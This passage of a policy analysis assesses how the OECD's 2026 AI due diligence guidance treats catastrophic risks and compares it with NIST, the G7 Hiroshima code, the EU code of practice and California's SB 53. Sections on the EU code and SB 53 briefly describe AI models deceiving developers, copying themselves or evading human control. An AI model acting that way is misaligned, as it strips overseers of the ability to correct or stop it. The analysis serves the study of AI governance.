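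In a variation, a university obtains the same system for a productivity study but also uses it to monitor its employees without their consent. The OECD finds that Company X did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the university had stated a harmless purpose and nothing marked it as a high-risk customer.

The OECD offers no scenario in which a customer uses a general-purpose model to make a pathogen. The developer in such a case would probably cite the university as a comparison, since the model has many harmless uses and a developer with millions of customers knows little about each one. The comparison only partly holds, because the missing safeguards also counted against Company X. Whether the developer contributed would therefore depend largely on how good its safeguards were.

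The OECD describes direct linkage as running through another entity with which the company does business. A private subscriber fits that description poorly, and a spy who steals the model does not fit it. Contribution could still apply to the theft if the developer's weak security made it easy.

A company's category can also change over time. In another of the OECD's scenarios, a company buys medical images from a supplier whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling them. The buyer is at first only linked to the harm, but if it keeps buying and does nothing, it may come to contribute to it. By the same reasoning, the longer a developer knows that users are getting round a filter and leaves it unchanged, the harder it is to argue that the developer is only linked to the resulting harm.

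### Investors and control points

Investors belong to Group 1. The OECD reports that venture capital investment in AI rose from about $6.4 billion in 2012 to $147 billion in 2024, and that by the third quarter of 2025 AI accounted for 56% of all venture capital by value. Early investors often help shape a young company's plans, which gives them leverage that later shareholders lack. The OECD suggests that investors include harm to others in their portfolio assessments and raise concerns with the companies they fund. If that fails, they can file shareholder resolutions, vote against directors, or sell their stakes and say publicly why they sold.

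The OECD offers modest evidence that such pressure works. A coalition of investors contacted 44 companies, focusing on those without public principles for their use of AI. Fourteen more companies then announced principles, which a company can do without changing its products. This brought the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark the coalition used.

A better reason to involve investors in catastrophic risk, which the OECD does not give, is that some of them have a financial motive to care about harm that the developer's own risk register would undercount. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies, for example, would lose money across its whole portfolio in a severe pandemic. A venture capital fund invested only in a few AI companies has a much weaker motive.

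The OECD also encourages companies to focus their checks on "control points", the few firms in a supply chain that deal with many others and that regulators already audit or soon will. It suggests that chip manufacturers, providers of foundation models (large models on which other companies build products) and very large online platforms may qualify. A hospital could then check whether the foundation model's developer carries out due diligence, instead of closely examining every other firm involved.

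This puts the attention in roughly the right place for catastrophic risk, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. It also means that thousands of customers may rely on the same few assessments, so they could all miss a danger that one developer overlooks. Customers have little power over a control point, and the OECD concedes that some developers of general-purpose AI and chip manufacturers are "difficult or impossible to disengage from". A customer in that position should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider if circumstances change, but these steps would put no pressure on a developer that knew its customers had no alternative.

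### The argument over naming risks

The OECD says it takes a "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance will "remain evergreen". It expects future research to fill in the details as understanding of AI changes.

OECD Watch was disappointed by the guidance, saying it fails to identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment and ignores governments, especially repressive ones, as users of AI. It still considers the guidance useful because the six steps cover matters that many parallel laws and standards miss.

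The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) was harsher. Its response, *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, published the same day as the guidance, calls the text "little more than a collection of broadly available information". TUAC wanted concrete recommendations on specific risks, which unions could have used to compare a company's practice with the OECD's standards. It also objected that the OECD overlooks collective bargaining.

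TUAC goes too far when it says the OECD makes no reference to the risks that AI poses to workers in the workplace, since the Company X scenario is about those risks. But its main complaint is sound. A company can follow a risk-agnostic text without raising a subject it finds awkward. Workers at least have unions that can raise it for them, but the future victims of a pandemic have no such representatives.

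The OECD's reason has some merit, since a list drawn up in 2023 would probably have covered little about AI agents. But an organisation can update a list, and the OECD announced plans to do something similar with an online tool that would help companies understand AI risks and compare national frameworks with the guidance. It scheduled the launch for the week of 29 June to 3 July 2026, the fiftieth anniversary of the MNE Guidelines.

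The promised AI tool does not appear to have launched. The OECD's advance programme for its anniversary forum listed a navigator of government policies, but no AI tool. The OECD released a tool for comparing due diligence policies that summer. According to the Croatian National Contact Point for Responsible Business Conduct's *OECD Launches New Tool for Comparing Due Diligence Policies* (2026), it compares 20 policies against the six steps. It covers due diligence in general, and the OECD has not presented it as the promised AI tool. Until the AI tool exists, the OECD's answer to its critics is incomplete, because there is no other agreed place for the specific risks it left out of the guidance.

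The OECD also credits Business at OECD, which represents employers, with review and feedback, alongside the unions and civil society groups. In the launch post, Abelson and Bijelic argue that companies that earn trust will find it easier to attract customers and enter foreign markets. In *OECD publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, Whittaker, a commercial lawyer, considers the guidance useful to companies other than the multinationals the OECD wrote it for. Whittaker's view is weak evidence that companies will change what they do, because lawyers who advise companies on such documents have a reason to take an interest in them.

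### Complaints

The OECD expects National Contact Points to use the guidance when they handle alleged breaches of the MNE Guidelines, and this could give it some force. OECD Watch advises civil society groups to cite it in complaints. The number of cases brought to the contact points has risen sharply, but by early December 2026 no complaint that relies on the AI guidance appears to have become public.

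The most prominent recent complaint about an AI developer went to human rights experts at the United Nations instead. On 3 December 2026, the environmental law organisation ClientEarth and the research group Leitmotiv asked them to clarify OpenAI's responsibilities for climate change. Leitmotiv's *Leading AI company OpenAI faces legal action over climate impact* (2026) puts the company's estimated emissions from 2026 to 2030 above the combined annual emissions of Norway and Ireland.

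A complaint to a National Contact Point about catastrophic risk would have to concern potential harm, which the MNE Guidelines cover. The complainant could ask which severe risks the developer had identified and what it had done about them. The developer could not settle the complaint by producing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the OECD expressly denies that the standard is equivalent to its own guidance. If the developer refused to take part, the National Contact Point could publish a statement saying so. OECD Watch wants governments to let National Contact Points also rule on whether a company has complied and recommend consequences for companies that will not engage.

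## What the OECD's 2026 guidance says about rare and severe risks

Only one sentence of the OECD's 2026 guidance deals directly with unlikely but very severe risks. It describes an AI system that has both very severe but less likely risks and very likely but less severe ones. The company should show that it is considering and monitoring both kinds, and that it has processes to respond to the risk it "considers most significant at that time". A National Contact Point could ask for evidence of the monitoring, but the company decides which risk to prioritize.

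### Severity and likelihood

In its 2026 guidance, the OECD keeps its 2018 definition of significance, which makes likelihood a factor in that decision. But it does not repeat the exception that made severity the predominant factor for human rights risks. The OECD calls likelihood "interlinked with" severity and says severity is "not an absolute concept".

Severity formally keeps its priority, but it probably carries less weight in practice. The OECD tells companies to use the new guidance together with the 2018 guidance, where the exception still stands. Its glossary also describes the UN principles, including the rule that the most severe harms come first, as aligned with the OECD's own standards. A lawyer could therefore argue that a developer must still put a possible mass killing ahead of a more likely but milder harm. But a compliance officer who worked only from the AI guidance would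 not learn of the exception, and would find an example in which the very severe risk may come second.

The example does improve on an ordinary risk register, where a risk can disappear if its exposure is low enough. A developer that thinks an AI-assisted pandemic very unlikely still has to show that it is monitoring the risk. The words "at that time" also matter, because the developer may have to move the risk up the list when tests show that a new model gives novices more help. The OECD also tells companies to consider, when they set priorities, that some risks enable others, which could have the same effect. Weak security, for example, makes it easier to steal a model, and a thief can then use it without the developer's filters.

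Monitoring still falls far short of prevention. The OECD also expects companies to make progress against "outcome-oriented and time-bound targets". Such targets suit a hiring program, because a company can count wrongful rejections. But a company that aims to cause no pandemics could meet that target for years without reducing the risk. For such a risk, it would have to set targets for its safeguards, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter refuses.

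### Examples of severe and likely harm

The OECD illustrates its ranking factors in a table. The examples of grave harm are an AI system that determines prison sentences, one that generates explicit images for blackmail, and one that tracks a group so that others can act against it. The examples of wide reach are data centres that strain local water supplies and a biased welfare system that ends financial aid for thousands of families. The example of harm that is hard to undo is a chatbot that recommends self-harm or violence.

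Some of these could lead to deaths, but none would kill large numbers of people at once. An assessor who used the table to calibrate a severity scale might give the welfare case the top score, leaving no higher score for a pandemic.

The OECD's two examples of likelihood rely on past reports. In one, there are numerous reports of misuse of similar AI systems. In the other, 20% of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content. The first catastrophe of its kind would have no such history. The OECD does not say that a lack of reports makes a harm unlikely, but it gives no example of other evidence, such as a laboratory test in which a model helps a novice with a dangerous procedure.

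The table also puts likelihood, probability and foreseeability in one column, although a catastrophe can be foreseeable without being probable. A company that equates the two may dismiss an improbable catastrophe as unforeseeable.

The guidance includes a list of potentially high-risk uses of AI, which the OECD compiled from the EU's AI Act and a G7 code of conduct. The first of its eight entries covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including ways AI could make weapons easier to develop or acquire. The others cover critical infrastructure, education (such as exam scoring), mental health advice and companionship, employment (such as CV sorting), essential services, law enforcement and migration.

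Listing a model that could help design a pathogen alongside a program that sorts CVs is reasonable if the purpose is to decide which systems to examine, since both should get a closer look. The OECD suggests that companies with too many AI systems to study each one closely use a questionnaire and escalate the systems that show signs of high risk. After that, only the company's own ranking distinguishes the two. The list also omits systems that might escape their developers' control and models that could help attackers break into computers.

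### Two stop rules

The OECD's instruction to stop is close to the one in *Framing Risk* (2023), a section of the online edition of NIST's AI framework.

| Part of the rule | NIST | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | "unacceptable negative risk levels" | None |
| Harm about to happen | "significant negative impacts are imminent" | "significant adverse impacts are imminent" |
| Harm under way | "severe harms are actually occurring" | The same words |
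| Catastrophic risk | "catastrophic risks are present" | None |
| What to do | Development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" | "it is important to cease" both "in a responsible manner" |
| When the duty ends | When the company can sufficiently manage the risks | The same |

The missing condition is the only specific one that could apply before any sign of an accident or attack. Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model gives novices substantial help in making a pathogen. Under NIST's rule, a catastrophic risk is arguably present and work should cease. Under the OECD's rule, the developer can point out that the model has harmed nobody and that no attack is imminent. "Imminent" normally means about to happen rather than possible, though a critic might argue that harm becomes imminent once the developer sets a release date.

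NIST also presents its conditions as examples of unacceptable risk, so a developer may have to stop in a case that NIST did not list. The OECD does not present its two conditions as examples of a broader category.

The OECD's rule is better placed in one respect, because NIST left its rule out of the Core, while the OECD includes its own among the practical examples for developers. But the OECD says that not every example will suit every situation. The main text of the same step is no stricter than the 2018 guidance. For harm that has not yet happened, it calls only for plans.

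The OECD gives no reason for leaving out catastrophic risks, and does not appear to have published drafts that would show when the difference arose. TUAC criticised the guidance for omitting risks to workers but did not raise this omission. OECD Watch had spent two years pressing for stronger wording, but it did not raise the omission either in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Without a drafting record, the omission is not evidence that governments considered the condition and rejected it.

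The passage on suspending an AI system differs in a similar way. It closely follows *Deployment corrections*, a think-tank paper on how developers should respond when a deployed model turns out to be dangerous. In that paper, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) wanted an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that is demonstrably capable of "catastrophic failure". The OECD asks for a "high bar" where a model is demonstrably capable of "adverse impacts". The OECD cites its own 2025 paper on incident reporting for this passage, so the wording may have changed there.

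The OECD's version covers more cases, but almost any AI model can have some adverse impact, and a requirement that covers nearly all models cannot realistically be as strict as one limited to models that could kill millions of people.

### Precautions and what triggers them

The guidance does include several precautions from work on frontier AI. The OECD attaches different triggers to them:

| Precaution | Trigger |
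|---|---|
| Train a smaller or weaker model first | The company is not confident that it can train a safe model at the planned scale |
| Secure the model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model | None; the advice applies throughout the system's life |
| Test the system by deliberately attacking it | The level of risk justifies it |
| Release the system in stages | The company adjusts access as evidence about risks emerges |
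| Restrict users, outputs, features or uses | There is a risk of misuse |
| Suspend the system temporarily or permanently | There is a risk of misuse; a response plan could define more specific triggers |

Training a smaller model first is the most promising of these for catastrophic risk, because a company can do it before a dangerous model exists. But the decision to do so depends on the developer's own confidence, so an overconfident developer would skip it, and the OECD says only that such companies "could consider" it. Securing the weights does not depend on the developer's confidence in this way, and the OECD separately tells companies to consider theft and internal misuse before deployment. The OECD is clearer on this point than ISO/IEC 42001, which a developer can read as covering harm only from deployment onwards.

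A response plan could provide the missing rule for when to stop. The OECD suggests that developers specify, before deployment, which scenarios call for a restriction, what signs would reveal them, who decides, and how binding the procedures are. A developer could commit to suspending a model as soon as a test crosses a stated threshold, but it could also write a plan that binds nobody.

O'Brien and colleagues designed their restrictions for catastrophic risks that testers miss, or that arise when someone makes a released model more capable. In one hypothetical case, a company raises its hourly limit on user prompts. Users then build more effective AI agents, and opposition forces use some of them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers whose work is critical to safety.

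The OECD lists the same five kinds of restriction, from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. It omits the warning by O'Brien and colleagues that these are largely unenforceable for open-source models, which people can run without the developer's permission. The guidance also covers developers who release such models, and suspending a model would do little once copies had spread.

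O'Brien and colleagues also advise developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, and to make exceptions to any promise of continuous service, so that customers cannot press them to restore a dangerous model. The OECD instead keeps its 2018 allowance for companies with contractual difficulties to stop harmful activities over time. Gradual withdrawal may be tolerable for a system that schedules shifts unfairly, but a contract that prevents a quick shutdown is dangerous when the model could help start a pandemic.

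### How much risk and how much effort

Under Step 1, companies set their own tolerance thresholds. The OECD suggests using these to rate severity and likelihood as low, medium or high, and to decide when to respond or investigate further. Each company therefore defines both the rating scale and the level of risk it will tolerate. Workers and other stakeholders should take part in writing the company's risk policies and could object to a careless threshold, but they can't veto it.

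The company may also weigh a safeguard against the benefits of deploying the system. Some weighing is unavoidable, since a filter that refused every question about viruses would obstruct doctors and vaccine researchers. Yet the UN does not let companies offset a human rights harm with a benefit elsewhere, and the OECD does not identify any level of harm at which companies must disregard the benefits.

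The 2026 guidance is in one way stricter than its predecessor about how much effort companies should put into mitigation. In 2018 the OECD wanted measures to match both the severity and the likelihood of a harm. It now says that mitigation should be proportionate to the company's circumstances, its size, its involvement in the harm and the harm's severity, and does not mention likelihood. A developer that ranked a catastrophe low because it was improbable could not use this passage to justify a weak safeguard as well.

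A company's small size could reduce the effort expected of it, however. A start-up with 20 employees might adapt a powerful model in a way that makes it dangerous, and the OECD does not say whether the start-up should then take modest precautions because it is small or extensive ones because the harm could be severe.

The guidance describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement". This standard is sensible for harms that occur often, because a company can learn from one year's mistakes and make fewer the next. It is much less suitable where the first serious failure could kill a million people. A developer might also strengthen its safeguards every year and still become more dangerous, if its models' ability to cause harm grew faster.

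### Harm that nobody can repair

Remediation under Step 6 begins only after actual harm, and it cannot bring back people who have died. Survivors could still receive care and compensation. The OECD also lists commemorations and prison sentences as remedies, and these may matter a great deal to bereaved families.

The OECD also does not ask developers of dangerous systems to set aside money or buy insurance in advance. If a company went bankrupt after a catastrophe, survivors with valid claims could go unpaid.

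Stopping the system afterwards may be of limited help. O'Brien and colleagues discuss a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. The developer can disable the account, but if the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed. The developer can then only try to prevent another case by changing the model or restricting access to it.

This makes prevention far more important for irreversible harm than for harm that a company can put right. Yet the OECD's ranking rule may give an unlikely, irreversible harm lower priority than a likelier one that a company could compensate for.

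### The OECD's separate work on thresholds

While its committees were preparing the guidance, the OECD was studying who should set limits on AI risk. In 2024 it held its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* on behalf of the co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures, who included the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An expert survey accompanied the consultation.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported the results of both. Three of its six authors were from the OECD. Of the 379 experts invited, 166 took part, rating statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Of all 98 statements, they disagreed most with the one that AI companies alone should set thresholds, which had a mean score of −1.43. The statement that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. The experts agreed most strongly,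 at 1.56, that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them.

These results are evidence against letting developers set their own risk tolerance, but they do not show what the alternative should be. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate at all, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds were appropriate. The experts also disagreed about whether a model's capabilities should determine when a developer pauses its work.

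Setting a numerical limit would be harder still. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, experts discussed the problem at a session with the UK AI Security Institute around the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Some participants doubted that anyone could set similar limits for frontier AI, because the systems keep changing and there are few past incidents to learn from. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. The organisers noted in the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* that 27 countries had already agreed on an ambition to identify thresholds for frontier AI risks.

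The guidance does not appear to use this work. Its reference list includes the paper by O'Brien and colleagues and the OECD's own papers on AI incidents, but not the thresholds survey or any OECD paper on future AI risks. Timing alone does not explain the survey's absence, because the survey came out in August 2025 and the list includes a web page that the OECD consulted that October. The guidance drew on a different expert group, the one on risk and accountability, but no public document shows whether that explains the absence.

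### The case for a general text

The best argument for leaving catastrophe out is that hardly any of the guidance's intended readers could cause a mass killing with AI. The OECD wrote for data suppliers, investors, banks, manufacturers and small firms as well as AI developers. A bank's compliance staff would do more good by checking its credit-scoring program than by writing about pandemics. The OECD also tells companies to consult more specific guidance, so it can leave frontier developers to rules written for them.

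A general text may also last longer. If the OECD had written a numerical limit into the guidance, it would have had little evidence for the number, and countries might have needed years to agree on a replacement. If it had singled out catastrophic risks while staying "risk-agnostic" about everything else, TUAC could fairly have asked why hypothetical deaths deserved more detail than labour abuses that were already happening.

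These are good reasons not to fill the guidance with rules for a few companies, but they do not justify the gap in the stop rule. NIST's framework also covers organisations of every size and sector, yet it includes a four-word condition about catastrophic risks. A bank without such a risk can ignore the condition. The OECD could also have kept severity ahead of likelihood for harms that kill people without naming any particular danger. It is already specific elsewhere, as in its entries on companionship chatbots and asylum claims.

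### Results on the five tests

The guidance narrowly fails the first test. It lists weapons risks among the high-risk uses, so a developer that follows it should look for them. But it has no general category for catastrophes, and the word "catastrophic" does not appear in its two chapters or its glossary.

On the second test, the duty to consider and monitor very severe risks should keep the risk of a rare disaster on record, but it does not stop a company from ranking that risk low. To avoid a low ranking, a company would have to turn to the human rights exception in the 2018 guidance.

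The guidance fails the third test because it lets companies set their own thresholds within the law. For catastrophic risk, it also fails the fourth test, because its instruction to stop applies only when harm is imminent or already happening.

Disclosure is again the strongest part of the guidance. In 2018 the OECD already wanted companies to publish their risks and the criteria they used to rank them. It now also asks for details of their safety tests and of attempts to get round their safeguards. Outsiders would have a good deal to examine, although the OECD does not require an independent check. A developer that ranked a catastrophe low might also leave it out of the published list. And companies need not disclose information that could endanger their competitive position, unless investors need it to make decisions and avoid being misled. A developer could therefore tell its investors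 about a catastrophic risk while withholding the details from the people whose lives it threatens.

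## Rules that single out severe AI risks: the G7 code, the EU code of practice and California's SB 53

The OECD can more easily leave catastrophic risk out of a general text if the developers of the most capable models are subject to separate, stricter rules. Three instruments address those developers directly. The Hiroshima code of conduct, from the G7 group of wealthy democracies, is voluntary. The EU's AI Act is binding, and a code of practice sets out one way to comply with it. California's SB 53 is a state law and the only one of the three that defines a catastrophe by a number of casualties.

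The OECD guidance's tables of related provisions list the G7's Hiroshima code under each of the first three due diligence steps, and Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act under the steps on assessing and preventing harm. The guidance also suggests that companies dealing with a high-risk developer ask whether it has committed to the Hiroshima code or to codes arising from EU law. The tables for those three steps omit SB 53. They include Korea's AI Basic Act, so the OECD did not exclude binding national laws, but California's governor signed SB 53 only four months before the OECD's committees approved the guidance.

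### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and published the code that October. The first of its 11 actions for developers of advanced AI lists risks that deserve attention. These include bias and threats to privacy, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves or train other models, and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to an entire city. The last entry is closer to a general category of catastrophe than anything in the OECD's guidance, although it could cover a long power cut across a city as well as the city's destruction. When the OECD drew on this code for its own list of high-risk uses, it kept the weapons but left out the self-copying models and the chain reaction.

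The OECD also runs a reporting framework, in which organisations answer questions about how they apply the code. The first questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, included a question on how an organisation classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", but none on thresholds. In the second version, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, organisations explain how they define the thresholds at which severe risks may be "unreasonable" unless adequately mitigated. Those without formal thresholds may describe their decision criteria instead. Organisations also explain who has the authority to approve a deployment and what evidence that person needs.

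This is an improvement because a developer now has to say at what point it would consider a risk too great, or visibly avoid the subject. But any threshold is an acceptable answer. Another question has tick-boxes for the standards an organisation uses, including ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework, the OECD's due diligence guidance and the EU code. A tick shows that the developer uses a document, but not whether the document changed any decision.

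By 19 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from about 45 organisations, 25 in the first round and 35 since 2 October 2026. Many organisations reported twice. The contributors include Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Paris's public transport operator and a Korean preparatory school. In May the OECD (2026) said more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version. One of them, the French developer Mistral AI, had no published report by late November. Meta and xAI are on neither the list of pledges nor the list of reports. The OECD publishes the submissions without reviewing or verifying them.

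### What the reports reveal

The OECD analysed 20 reports from the first round. Its *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that developers of highly capable models had adopted capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on risks to society as a whole. An earlier OECD summary, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, reported that most organisations were either adding AI risk to their overall risk management or setting up separate AI governance. The OECD reports these as a single finding, but they are very different choices for a rare disaster, because the first can put a pandemic in the same risk register as a lost contract.

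Comparing companies is difficult. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 reports of 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, one concentrated on particular models, and ten mixed the two. The paper recommended stronger verification of the information. Participants strongly objected to any ranking of reports, because it could penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their objection is reasonable, since a developer that admits a weakness should not rank below one that conceals it. Yet a government or a large customer needs to know which developer tolerates more danger, and comparable answers on thresholds could show this without scores.

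OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question very differently in the reports they filed in April 2025. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes two systems for classifying risk. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" capability level needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the associated risks before deployment, and a "Critical" model needs them before further development. Under its enterprise risk framework, OpenAI sorts risks into types such as compliance, security and reputational, rates their likelihood and their impact on users, the public and OpenAI, and compares the result with its risk tolerance. Help with chemical and biological attacks is on the same list of concerns as privacy, fairness and transparency.

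OpenAI therefore treats catastrophic risk separately and also includes it in the common list. It does not explain which system prevails when the two conflict. The Preparedness Framework should prevail, because its rule for a Critical model depends on what the model can do, no matter how unlikely an attack is rated in the enterprise system. But someone at OpenAI has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, and could do so using the company's ordinary risk tolerance.

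Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question on classification in one sentence, which directs readers to the company's Transparency Hub. Most of its other answers also direct readers there, and several point to its Responsible Scaling Policy. A reader who follows the links may find more detail than in OpenAI's report. However, Anthropic can change the linked pages, so the OECD's dated copy does not preserve the thresholds that applied when Anthropic filed it. The hub, Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, lists the company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as relevant to the Hiroshima code, another case of a general standard serving as evidence under a specialised one.

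Both companies have since filed new reports, which the OECD published on 2 October 2026.

### Article 55 and the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The EU defines these risks as ones specific to the most capable models that could greatly affect its market, public health, safety or security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

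In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* observed that the computing threshold captured all the frontier models of the time. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter, including Yoshua Bengio, warn in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that it may soon capture hundreds of models. They want the European Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier, which would keep regulators' attention on the few models that could contribute to a catastrophe.

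The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI, turns Article 55 into a sequence of steps. In its safety and security chapter, four specified systemic risks are compulsory subjects of assessment:

- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
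- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A company that signs the code must also look for other systemic risks. It estimates the probability and severity of harm from each risk, in numbers or in words, and compares the results with acceptance criteria it wrote beforehand. For the four specified risks, the criteria must include risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on a model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the company decides in advance what it will do if the next model is more dangerous.

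Suppose a developer sets three tiers for biological weapons. A first-tier model gives a novice no more help than a textbook would, a second-tier model helps with some of the difficult steps, and a third-tier model can guide a novice through the whole process. The developer decides that a third-tier model is unacceptable without much stronger safeguards. Its tests then place a new model near the top of the second tier. The code requires a safety margin, which has to allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out everything the model can do, that users make it more capable after release, and that someone gets round its safeguards. With a reasonable margin, the developer would have to treat this model as if it had reached the third tier.

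A catastrophe that has never happened before is hard to handle in a risk register. Capability tiers avoid much of this difficulty because a laboratory can test how much help a model gives, but someone still has to decide how much help is too much.

Under Commitment 4, the company may proceed with development, release or use only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take steps such as adding safeguards, or restricting or withdrawing the model, and then reassess the risks. This goes well beyond the OECD's instruction to stop when harm is imminent or already under way.

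The company gives its safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what would make that reasoning fail. Independent outside evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. If there is a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the company must make a first report within five days even if nobody has been hurt.

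The code also includes a principle of proportionality, under which the amount of scrutiny and the detail of reports should match the systemic risk. This is sensible if the developer assesses the risk accurately, but one that underestimates it will also examine it less closely and tell the AI Office less about it.

### Signatories and enforcement

The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to catastrophic risk. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

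Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. Enforcement for new models has therefore begun. The later date matters less because it covers models on the market before August 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

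### California's definition of catastrophe

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up with less revenue could train a very dangerous model and avoid most of these duties.

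Under the act, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
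- committing a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Under this definition, a company can no longer treat a ruinous lawsuit and a mass killing as the same kind of event. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. A company also does not have to argue about whether "severe" includes a biased hiring program.

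But SB 53 makes no distinction above 50 casualties, so a developer can give an attack that injures 51 people the same priority as one that kills a million. Some disasters also do not fit the act's list of causes. For example, it largely does not cover the correlated failures in the Berkeley researchers' guidance, which could kill more than 50 people without any weapon, crime or loss of control.

### General standards inside a separate regime

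A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework describes:

- how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices
- what thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- how it applies safeguards and reviews them before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
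- how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights

NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 fall under the first item. A developer might explain that it organises its work by NIST's four functions and keeps the records that an ISO auditor expects. It would still have to write the rest of its framework, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which neither document supplies. California thus uses general standards within a regime that has its own definition of catastrophe, whereas the OECD treats specialised rules as related provisions in a general process.

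The first item is still a modest duty. The developer must describe its approach to incorporating standards, but the act does not specify which standards it must adopt or how much of them. A company that adopted little from any standard could probably comply by describing its approach honestly.

The act requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The act also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger.

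The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. Theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury, so this provision does not require a developer to report that a thief has a dangerous model but has not yet used it. The main incident that qualifies before anyone is harmed is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for updates to SB 53 that would address danger earlier by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity.

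### Who writes the thresholds

Developers still set their own thresholds under all three instruments. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found that the companies' fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It recommended that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk and reverse the "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

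CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, acknowledges that providers choose their own acceptable level of risk under the EU code. But it argues that they must choose it in advance and in measurable terms, so they cannot change it when a deployment decision approaches. This is a good answer to the danger that a company with a finished model and impatient customers will find reasons to call the remaining risk acceptable, though it addresses only that danger. A written risk tier makes that harder to do unnoticed.

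It does not help with a threshold that was too lax from the start. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, based its template *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) mainly on the EU chapter. The template has headings for risk acceptance and for the estimated time until a model reaches a higher tier. It combines example language with placeholders, and a developer could fill in every part and still set lax thresholds.

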